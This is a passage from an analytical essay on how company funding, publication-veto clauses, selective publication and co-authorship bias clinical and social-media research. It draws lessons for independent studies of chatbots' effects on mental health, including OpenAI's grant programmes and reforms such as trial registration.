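Readers of the resulting papers would rarely have known about the terms. Of 268 published trials with a known agreement, 197 did not mention it. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials gave the company a right to review or disapprove.

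These clauses may affect publication less than their wording suggests. Researchers published 61% of the trials with a restrictive agreement and 72% of those without one. The unrestricted group had only 39 trials, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Academics had also formally sponsored most of the unrestricted trials, so the agreements weren't the only difference between the groups. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether a company had used its rights, and they say they can't estimate how much the agreements changed or delayed papers.

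A smaller Danish study separated the clauses that they had to merge. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Gøtzsche was one of the authors. The trials gave companies these rights:

| Company's right | Trials (of 42) |
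|---|---|
| See papers or presentations in advance | 30 |
| Comment, with researchers free to ignore the comments | 14 |
| Comment, with researchers obliged to comply | 13 |
| Delay publication | 21 |
| Bar publication for a set period | 22 |

Many trials appear in several rows. The third row is the most worrying, because binding comments give a company almost as much power as a veto. In 23 trials the company could also end the study early for any reason, which can prevent an unwelcome result from being produced.

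### What universities say they will accept

US medical schools described stricter standards. In 2004 Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed the offices that negotiate the schools' trial contracts, and 107 of 122 responded. According to Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results are published.

*Drug trial agreements called into question* (Croasdale, 2005) emphasises that the offices were more willing to grant sponsors other kinds of influence. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41% would let it forbid researchers to share the data with third parties after the trial. Sixty-nine percent said that competition for research funds pressured administrators to compromise on contract terms.

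The American survey and the Danish protocols contradict each other less than they appear to, because they cover different countries and, for the most part, different years. The survey also recorded what administrators said they would approve, whereas the protocols recorded terms already in place. These can differ: in 1988, UCSF would have said that it did not let sponsors block publication, yet Dong signed a contract that year giving her sponsor that power.

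In another survey, which JAMA published beside Dong's trial, Blumenthal and colleagues asked 2,167 life scientists about their own behaviour. Of these, 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of that group said that one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. That is about 115 people, or 5% of everyone surveyed. The true figure may be higher, since people are often reluctant to admit to this. Rennie points out that it is also unclear how many of the delays came from sponsors, because scientists can dislike their own results too.

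### How 51% became 94%

A few missing papers can badly distort what readers believe. The clearest demonstration concerns antidepressants. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the FDA the results of all its main trials, including the failures. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's records on 12 drugs with what journals had published about the same 74 trials:

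| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who read every published paper would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive.

Two practices produced the difference. If the same 51 trials had been published but every paper had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51, or 73%, would have been positive. Leaving the other trials unpublished would therefore have been enough to raise the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. Presenting negative or questionable trials as successes, as 11 papers did, raised it further to 94%.

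The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's data (0.31). Selective publication exaggerated a benefit that was still there in the complete records.

Better contracts would have fixed only part of this. A ban on company vetoes might have released some of the 22 missing trials with unwelcome results, but it would not have stopped authors from emphasising a more flattering outcome. It is also unclear from the 2008 paper whether companies and authors failed to submit the missing studies or journals rejected them.

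Publication had improved by the time Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their disappointing results stated openly, six did not appear at all, and two appeared together in a paper that highlighted a positive pooled result. Open reporting of unsuccessful trials had risen from 11% to 47%. (The new paper counts the older trials slightly differently, as 4 of 37 rather than 3 of 36.)

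Counted the same way, 50% of the newer trials were positive, but 17 of the 24 published ones, or 71%, seemed to be. The exaggeration of the average effect fell from 0.10 standard deviations to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. Five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, while the two newest drugs had no unpublished or reframed trials. New rules on trial registration probably helped, but Turner and colleagues note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

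Researchers could measure this bias only because the FDA had a full list of trials. Chatbot developers don't have to submit every experiment on their users to a regulator before releasing a product. If a developer tested ten changes and published the three that made users less lonely, an outsider who read all three papers could not tell what was missing.

### When the company is also the researcher

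Publication clauses protect outside academics, but a company's own researchers generally need its permission to publish anything. The public may learn about their unpublished work only from a leak or a lawsuit.

In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened to people who stopped using Facebook. The study, called Project Mercury, became public through a lawsuit that school districts brought against Meta and other platforms. According to a filing by the districts' lawyers that drew wide attention in November 2025, people who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers alleged that Meta cancelled further work instead of publishing the result, which it attributed internally to the influence of negative media coverage on participants. Some employees disagreed, according to the filing, and one compared keeping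 quiet to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting its documents selectively. The objection to the method is reasonable, because people know when they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But every study of this kind has the same weakness, including the election project's experiment with leaving Facebook. The academics later reported that people who stayed away longer felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. They could publish this unflattering result, along with its limitations, because their contract gave Meta no veto. Meta could have published Project Mercury and stated its limitations too.

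Washington, D.C. is suing Meta over harm to young users, and a Superior Court judge in the case has examined how the company's lawyers dealt with its researchers. In October 2025, the judge ruled that Meta could not keep some of its legal communications confidential. US courts normally protect such communications, but not when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, quote the ruling as saying that Meta's researchers came under pressure to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability".

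Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. The ruling decided whether the District could see certain documents, not whether Meta had broken the law. Lawyers also have legitimate reasons to correct a report that claims more than its data support. Still, Meta's answer doesn't address the main concern, because a company can keep a finding on file and leave it out of every report that anyone else reads.

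Documents from another case suggest that some research never began. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, which describes recently unredacted filings. Litigation documents show real internal discussions, but lawyers select them to help win their case.

A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown him how people would misinterpret and misrepresent it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). His worry is fair, since even a representative of *Science* overstated the election studies' findings. But leaked slides are easy to misread partly because they come without the methods, the full results or anyone free to explain them, so publishing the whole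 study would make it harder for critics to exaggerate.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter said the company had grown reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* and is the former Facebook data scientist who criticised the size of the election experiments. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company.

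OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous and said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects. That aim is sensible but doesn't answer the complaint, since OpenAI could build solutions and still publish the research.

This is weak evidence about OpenAI's research on mental health. The company has published unwelcome findings on that subject, but outsiders can't tell whether they are typical of what its researchers find. Reluctance to publish is also harder to prove than a veto, because a discouraged researcher may never write the paper.

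### What a company can reasonably ask to check

Companies have good reasons to read a paper about their users before it is published. A person's job, town and illness may be enough to identify them in a chat log even if the researchers have removed the name. If a paper quotes wording that gets past a suicide safeguard, other people could use it. Outside researchers also make factual mistakes about systems they did not build, for example about which model wrote a reply.

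A narrow clause can deal with all three. It could give the company 30 days to respond and treat silence as consent. Within that time, the company could require the researchers to remove anything that identifies a person. It could also ask them to withhold a specific security weakness for up to 60 more days while engineers fix it. The company could comment in writing on everything else, including errors of fact, but the researchers would decide what to change. If the two sides disagreed about whether a passage was a privacy or security risk, someone independent would decide. The University of California already had the same time limits when Dong signed her contract, although its extra 60 days were for patents.

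Suppose a team finds that a chatbot's memory feature makes lonely users more dependent, and sends the developer its manuscript on March 1. By March 31, the developer asks the team to paraphrase a message that mentions a rare illness and to leave out a phrase that defeats a safeguard. It also points out that the model changed halfway through the study. The team paraphrases the message, holds back the phrase until May 30 at the latest, and reanalyses the data to account for when the model changed. If the developer also thinks the effect is too small to matter, it can publish a reply.

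Some errors take longer than a month to fix. If Facebook had discovered during such a review that its dataset left out half of its US users, 30 days would not have been enough to rebuild the data. Most researchers would agree to wait, because they don't want to publish a wrong result. The clause should allow an extension only if the researchers agree to it.

The contract also needs an exception for danger. Nancy Olivieri, a Canadian doctor, was testing a drug that removes excess iron from the body when she found signs that it was losing its effect and might be harming patients. She had signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer but presented her findings at a scientific meeting over its objections, and afterwards feared a lawsuit, according to Rennie. A researcher who finds that a chatbot is encouraging users to harm themselves should be free to warn them, their doctors and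 regulators at once. The exact wording that triggers the behaviour can stay private while the company fixes the problem.

These rights are of little use if the company can withdraw the data, as Immune Response did with some of it. The agreement should therefore require the company to deliver the full dataset and keep it available until the paper is published and other researchers have had time to check it.

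Ethics committees should also see the terms before a study starts. SPIRIT, a set of guidelines for trial protocols, recommends that researchers disclose any restrictions on publication in the protocol. In Paludan-Müller and colleagues' sample, none of the 30 trials that restricted publication told participants so in the consent documents. People who agree to share conversations about suicidal thoughts probably expect someone to learn from them, so they should be told before they sign whether a company could keep the results private.

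## Do company money and company co-authors change what studies conclude?

Researchers who are free to publish may still take the company's money or rely on its staff. Medical researchers have studied the effects of such ties for decades. Their largest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers examined more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

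Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if half of the independent studies had favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Chance is unlikely to explain either figure (95% confidence intervals 1.17 to 1.37 and 1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

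Some of the gap arises when researchers interpret their results. Conclusions agreed with the results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in independent ones. If 90% of independent studies drew conclusions that matched their data, about 75% of sponsored studies would.

Lundh and colleagues found little sign that companies run worse trials. Reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist that covers whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether staff could guess the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what, and whether many people dropped out. Sponsored studies did as well as independent ones on most items, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. But the checklist assesses one published study at a time, so it doesn't detect unpublished trials, and a trial can pass every item while comparing a drug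 with a weak alternative.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

Companies might also get better results because they pay to test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three that had other funding. With so few trials, luck would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so Oostrom combined many such comparisons.

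Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective on average when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, with its advantage over the other treatments rising from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.52. Selective publication explained most of this gap. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published when their own drug did well, and the gap shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain the gap.

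Across medicine, the effect may be smaller. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. It used a ratio that falls below 1 when commercially funded trials exaggerate a treatment's effect. The overall ratio was 0.95, but its uncertainty interval (0.85 to 1.06) includes 1, so the result is compatible with no exaggeration.

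The result depended on how the eight studies measured company involvement. When they considered only whether a company had paid, the ratio was 1.06, which showed no sign of exaggeration. When they considered whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial, it was 0.88. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a relapse by 30%, an odds ratio of 0.70, trials with a high risk of company influence would report 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.62, a cut of 38%.

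Nejstgaard and colleagues say other researchers need to confirm this. Researchers building a larger database reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 at the Peer Review Congress, based on only about a fifth of their trials. If the distinction holds, a company's role in the design, analysis and writing matters more than its funding.

Oostrom's larger effect may be specific to psychiatry, where results depend on ratings of mood and behaviour. Many of the trials also predate public registries. Both are reasons to worry about chatbot studies, which rely on similar ratings and seldom appear in a registry that lists everything a company has tried.

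### How a sound study can favour its sponsor

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker alternatives. *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials* (O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of the meditation app Headspace, with 994 participants, that compared mindfulness sessions with both a muscle relaxation podcast and a waiting list. The mindfulness group had less anxiety and depression than the waiting-list group, but no less than the podcast group. A company could truthfully advertise the comparison with the waiting list. Similarly, a companion chatbot might reduce loneliness compared with doing nothing, but not compared with a weekly call from a volunteer.

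Researchers also choose what to measure and when. Twitter (now X) studied whether user-written notes correcting false posts reduced engagement with those posts, but measured engagement only after a note appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on industry influence, object that most sharing had already happened by then. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 shares, 800 of them before the note. If the note halves the remaining 200, it cuts later sharing by 50% but total sharing by only 10%.

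A company can also fund research on causes of a problem other than its own product. Coca-Cola funded extensive work on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but the research drew attention away from sugar. A chatbot developer could likewise fund many good studies on which personality traits make users dependent, but few on whether the chatbot's memory or flattery does.

Finally, a company can fund researchers whose usual methods already tend to produce results it likes. Suppose 100 teams study whether a chatbot makes people dependent. Fifty run two-week trials, which find harm 10% of the time, and the other fifty run year-long trials, which find it 60% of the time. If every team does one study, 35 of the 100 studies find harm. If the company then pays for each short-trial team to do four studies instead of one, 50 of 250 find harm, and the share falls from 35% to 20%.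 No researcher has changed methods or hidden results, and the funded teams can truthfully say that the company never interfered.

### What company co-authors do

In drug trials, company employees are usually much more than names on a paper. Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, examined 200 recent trials from leading medical journals. Companies had fully funded all of them, and each had at least one academic author. Employees of the funder co-authored 173 of the papers. The two sides divided the work unevenly:

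| Stage | Trials involving the funder | Trials involving academic authors |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 173 (87%) | 167 (84%) |
| Data analysis | 146 (73%) | 79 (40%) |
| Reporting | 173 (87%) | 197 (99%) |

In around half of the trials, the company or its contractors analysed the data without any academic author. Academics handled every stage themselves in only eight. (The journal first printed the funders' figure for design as 183 trials, or 92%, and later corrected it to 173.)

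Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed the lead academics. Of the 80 who replied, 67 were still working with the company or would do so again. Three reported a delay to publication, and nine reported disagreements, generally minor. Academics could also influence a trial's design. One team insisted on a placebo group to assess safety, and the reluctant sponsor eventually agreed.

Only 29 of the 80 lead academics who answered the survey said that academics had the final say on the study's design. In 17 cases, the replies revealed work by company or contract staff that the published paper did not properly credit. One academic, listed last on the paper (often the senior position), did not know who had written the first draft. The survey may understate such problems, since 120 lead academics did not answer and those who did may not have seen everything the company did.

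None of this shows that company co-authors change results. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena and colleagues (2023) compared 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with an industry author and 78.8% of those without one. The gap might exist because employees influenced the results, or because companies assign their own staff to the products they expect to succeed. The difference between trials where only industry analysts handled the data and other trials was smaller (92.7% against 87.4%) and could easily be due to chance.

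An academic's other dealings with industry may matter as well. In a 2017 study summarised by Medical Brief, Ahn and colleagues found that trials were more likely to have positive results if the lead investigator had financial ties to the industry. The odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high, after adjusting for who funded the trial. If half of the trials led by investigators without ties were positive, about 78% of those led by investigators with ties would be. The estimate is imprecise (1.7 to 7.7), and companies may prefer to hire investigators with a record of successful trials. Still, the finding is a reason to disclose past grants and consulting as well as the current study's funding.

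### Trials of mental health apps

Mental health apps are closer to chatbots, but there is much less evidence on them. O'Daffer and colleagues found 14 randomised trials of Headspace and only one of its main rival, Calm. Seven of the Headspace trials reported a conflict of interest involving the company, most often free subscriptions for participants. In two, employees helped design, run and analyse the trial. A simple count of "trials with ties" treats these two very different kinds of involvement as the same.

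Half of the 14 Headspace trials also depended on the company for records of how much participants had meditated. Only five were preregistered. Most had about 100 participants or fewer, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. There are too few trials to show whether company involvement changed the findings.

*Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions* (2026) is broader, covering 229 trials of apps and other digital tools for mental health, sleep, nutrition and maternal health. Developers were directly involved in 73% of them. Trials with developer involvement were more likely to be preregistered than independent ones, which counts in their favour, but they also had 1.23 times the odds of reporting significant results, after weighting by sample size.

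That last figure is less certain than its published interval of 1.16 to 1.31 suggests. The interval is too narrow for a comparison of 229 trials. If each trial counted once, the narrowest possible interval would be about 0.7 to 2.2. The weighting probably treated participants as separate trials. The true effect of developer involvement could be large, small or absent.

### Half of the papers, a fifth of the researchers

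The most detailed count of industry ties outside medicine is in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It searched public records for three kinds of tie between an author and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X: funding, employment, or a paper written with a company employee. A tie counted if it fell within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which ranges from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

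The study found a tie for 49% of the articles, but readers could identify one from the article itself in only 20%. Of 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

About half of the articles had ties to a company, but only 21% of the 1,210 authors did, because one author with ties was enough for an article to count. If 21% of researchers have ties and teams form at random, 61% of four-person teams will include at least one researcher with ties (1 − 0.79⁴). Support was also very concentrated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had received money from a company or worked with its staff, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total.

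Past co-authorship was the most common tie and is the hardest to interpret. A professor whose former student finished their joint paper after joining Google counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Meta's grants, though the first may have nothing to gain from pleasing Google. Co-authorship can still matter, especially for someone who hopes to get data from the company again, but it doesn't show that the company influenced the later article.

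But public records miss a lot of funding. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that public sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The count could also miss consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts. So it probably includes many trivial ties and misses some important ones. Other researchers can't easily check it, because the team is withholding its data to protect the people in it.

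Editors and reviewers had ties too. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had at least one, and 11% of the papers that editors with ties handled came from their own recent co-authors. Among 82 reviewers who had let journals publish their names, about 30% had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used that rate to estimate ties among anonymous reviewers, and concluded that about 80% of the articles had at least one tie among their authors, editors and reviewers. This estimates how many articles industry could have influenced, not how many it did, since a reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher may still judge an article harshly.

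Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that companies steer attention towards users and away from products, but misinformation researchers may just need more help from companies. In mental health research, the share of articles with ties was about as expected from the rest of the sample. The team compared only topics, so the study doesn't show whether articles with ties reached conclusions more favourable to social media.

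Accusing researchers of having company ties can also do harm. In October 2026, newly released court documents described Meta's efforts to undermine Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who warns that social media harms children's mental health. Cailin O'Connor, a co-author of both papers on industry influence, reads the documents as evidence that Meta planned to design studies to favour it (*What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, 2026). The news coverage also cast doubt on academics who disagree with Haidt. One of them, Candice Odgers, replied that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to shape her public statements (*No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, 2026). Many of Haidt's academic critics knew nothing about Meta's campaign, according to boyd (*No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, 2026). Researchers can agree with a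 company for good reasons, and readers who assume otherwise may dismiss sound evidence.

### OpenAI's grants

In December 2025, OpenAI offered outside researchers up to $2 million in grants to study AI and mental health (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). Individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications, and its own researchers and experts chose among them. If every grant were $100,000, the money would cover only 20 projects, so OpenAI had a great deal of choice. OpenAI says it has notified the winners, but the announcement doesn't name them. A public list of the winners and their methods would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI had favoured studies unlikely to find harm.

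A second programme followed in September 2026, with $5 million for research on users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI published much fuller terms this time (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026):

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Size | Up to $1 million per project |
| Selection | A panel of internal experts and advisers |
| Independence | One of the criteria is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, favourable or not |
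| Preference | May favour studies involving ChatGPT |
| Reporting | An update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report to OpenAI |
| Publication | Strongly encouraged, but not a condition of funding |

The independence criterion and the requirement that applicants disclose their other industry funding are both welcome. The preference for ChatGPT makes sense because so many people use it, and it means OpenAI is inviting scrutiny of its own product. OpenAI will also fund research on design choices and safeguards, not only on users' personal characteristics.

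Other terms are less reassuring. The panel will consider how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, which outsiders can't see in full. OpenAI will receive a report on every project, while the public may hear about only some. If the teams with the most unfavorable results decide not to publish, the published record will mislead readers even though OpenAI has blocked nothing. Requiring every grantee to post at least a short summary of results would solve this with little extra work.

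Winners may also have to sign a grant agreement, and the announcement doesn't describe the agreement's terms on publication. The announcement also doesn't offer researchers any usage data. OpenAI planned to notify winners by November 13, 2026.

### Can a small grant do harm?

Matias and Epps called the December programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company gains credit for supporting science while giving too little money and information for the science to succeed. They compare the maximum grant of $100,000 with the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. They also argue that OpenAI is withholding its records of how people use ChatGPT, which are what researchers need most.

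The costs of a trial support their point. The OpenAI–MIT trial paid participants $100 each, or $98,100 in total. The largest December grant would have covered those payments but left almost nothing for staff. At the same rate, a $5,000 grant would pay for 50 participants. With 25 people in each of two groups, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the average effect of antidepressants in the FDA's data. The trial would usually miss a moderate harm, and a company could then cite the study as evidence of safety.

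But Matias and Epps go too far when they say that such studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results". OpenAI's December call also asked for work that needs neither a large sample nor company records, such as finding slang for mental distress that automated classifiers miss. Participants in the Character.AI study received about $9,300 in total, and the Stanford-led team learned a lot from the chat logs of 19 people. Small grants suit projects like these, provided nobody presents the results as proof that chatbots are safe.

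The September programme partly addresses the complaint about money but not the one about data. Its maximum grant is well above the institute's median, although $5 million would still fund fewer than eight projects of median size. A team with $1 million could run a good trial with volunteers but couldn't study the rare crises that only OpenAI's logs contain in large numbers.

Taking company money can also limit whom researchers can study. Matias and Epps report from their own projects that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists it has funded. A researcher who accepts a $5,000 grant could therefore lose access to the people who know most about the worst cases. The grant could also give lawyers an easy way to attack the researcher's testimony later.

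Instead, they want AI companies to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science. The Human Genome Project set aside the same share for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. More money would help, but companies could still favour convenient methods if they chose the projects.

Still, there is a reasonable case for accepting company grants. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) argues that reviewers should not mark down a study merely because a company paid for it. The paper responds to a survey of trials in three leading medical journals, which found that industry-funded trials were more likely to use blinding and to post their results in a public registry.

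Oostrom's findings suggest a way to reconcile their view with the Cochrane review, in which the gap remained even when sponsored trials looked as sound as independent ones. If most of the bias comes from trials that are never published, any particular sponsored trial may be sound while the published collection is misleading. Discounting the sound trial wouldn't supply the missing results. Readers of a company-funded chatbot study should examine its methods, and those reading many such studies should also ask whether others went unpublished.

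The terms of a grant therefore matter more than which company offers it when a researcher is deciding whether to apply. A grant is fairly safe if the researcher chooses the question, owns the data, has a guaranteed right to publish and doesn't depend on the company for the next grant. It is a poor choice if the project needs records the company won't provide, or if bereaved families are central to the research.

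### Good and thin disclosure

Readers can't apply these tests if papers leave out the relevant facts, and even medical journals are often vague. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared cholesterol drugs. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed what the sponsor had done. Rasmussen and colleagues found papers with as many as 18 authors making some version of the claim that "all authors" had analysed and interpreted the data. Readers can't tell from such a claim who ran the statistics.

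Research on chatbots has similar gaps. For example, readers can't learn from the main texts of the two OpenAI–MIT papers who paid for the trial. Readers of Microsoft's five-week study, which included its own Copilot, can see from the company's name that it had an interest in the result, but not whether anyone outside the company could have changed the design or published an unwelcome finding.

Some researchers with OpenAI funding have been more forthcoming, including the Stanford-led team that studied delusional conversations and the team that coded reports to the Human Line Project, a support group. The second team also disclosed that one of its members runs the group, so readers can see the team's interests on both sides.

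The competing-interests statement by Bak-Coleman and colleagues is a good model. It lists a paid talk at Amazon, conference accommodation covered by Google and Meta, a 2018 Meta grant that paid the researcher nothing, and Microsoft's support for a university centre that two of the authors belong to. The team also suggests that independent researchers replace the standard "no competing interests" with a sentence stating that they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment at the companies concerned. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit their published social media research and correct it where authors broke the rules, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

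A long list of ties is still less useful than an account of who did what. For the imagined study of whether memory makes lonely users dependent, a thin statement would be: "Two authors are employees of the developer." A useful one might read:

> The developer paid $200,000 and supplied the chat logs. The university team chose the question and outcomes. A company engineer, who is a co-author, selected the accounts and removed personal details. The university's statistician analysed the individual records. The developer had 30 days to comment and could require changes only to protect privacy or security. One university author had received a separate $50,000 grant from the developer two years earlier.

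This takes less than a minute to read and points a sceptic to the engineer's selection of accounts, which the university team could not check itself.

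## Which drug-trial reforms worked, and would they work for chatbot studies?

Since 2000, governments, journals and some drug companies have tried several ways to prevent drug-trial results from going missing or being reshaped. The evidence on how well these worked is uneven.

### Registration, and the fall from 57% to 8%

Registration is preregistration in an official public database. Before a trial starts, the team enters it there and names its primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked.

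The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports that in 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not registered before enrolling participants. In 2007, after the scandals over antidepressants, Congress made registration compulsory for many trials, according to *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency*. Sponsors now have 21 days after enrolling the first participant to register, and must specify how and when they will measure each outcome.

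The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

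Kaplan and Irvin also found a plausible explanation. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the trial researchers had been free to choose a main result afterwards, they could have presented almost half of the trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

But the registered trials in this sample are exactly the ones published after 2000, so nobody can separate the effect of registering from anything else that changed around then. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials it funded. Kaplan and Irvin mention both possibilities and say their study can't establish a cause.

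The dates in their tables raise further doubts. Thirteen of the later trials came out before the journals' rule took effect in 2005, and only one of those showed a benefit, so the fall in positive results had already happened. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened. Many of these teams must have registered well after starting work, which is much weaker protection than registering beforehand.

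A change in what the trials measured is a weaker explanation for the decline. Earlier trials more often measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width (16 of 30, against 4 of 25 later trials), and treatments may improve those more easily than they prevent deaths. Yet the share showing a benefit also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Registration probably contributed to the decline, but these trials can't show how much.

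Registration would be the easiest reform to apply to chatbot trials, because it costs little and needs no company data. It already lets readers of the OpenAI–MIT trial see that the main finding, about time spent with ChatGPT, was not one of the two questions in the public plan. For studies of existing chat logs, researchers should also state in the plan what company staff had already seen in the data.

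### Posting the results

A registry can reveal that a trial is missing, but readers still need its results. The 2007 law requires sponsors to post a summary within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. According to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, a survey of US academic organisations, the summary must include every serious adverse event and all deaths, whatever the cause. An equivalent rule for chatbot studies would require researchers to report a participant's suicide attempt even if the study was about loneliness.

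The law seems to have worked well for trials that companies used to get drugs approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after it:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Trials with results in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
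| Non-positive trials that journals never published or that appeared with a misleading interpretation | 17 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The last row is encouraging but is based on only six later trials. If the law had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

Compliance is much worse across medicine as a whole. In March 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in this field, write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026) that in their experience results usually go unreported because the sponsor missed a deadline, lost the responsible employee or never decided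 whose job it was. The FDA's percentage is consistent with both explanations. Finding out which matters more would require obtaining the missing results and checking whether they are worse than the posted ones.

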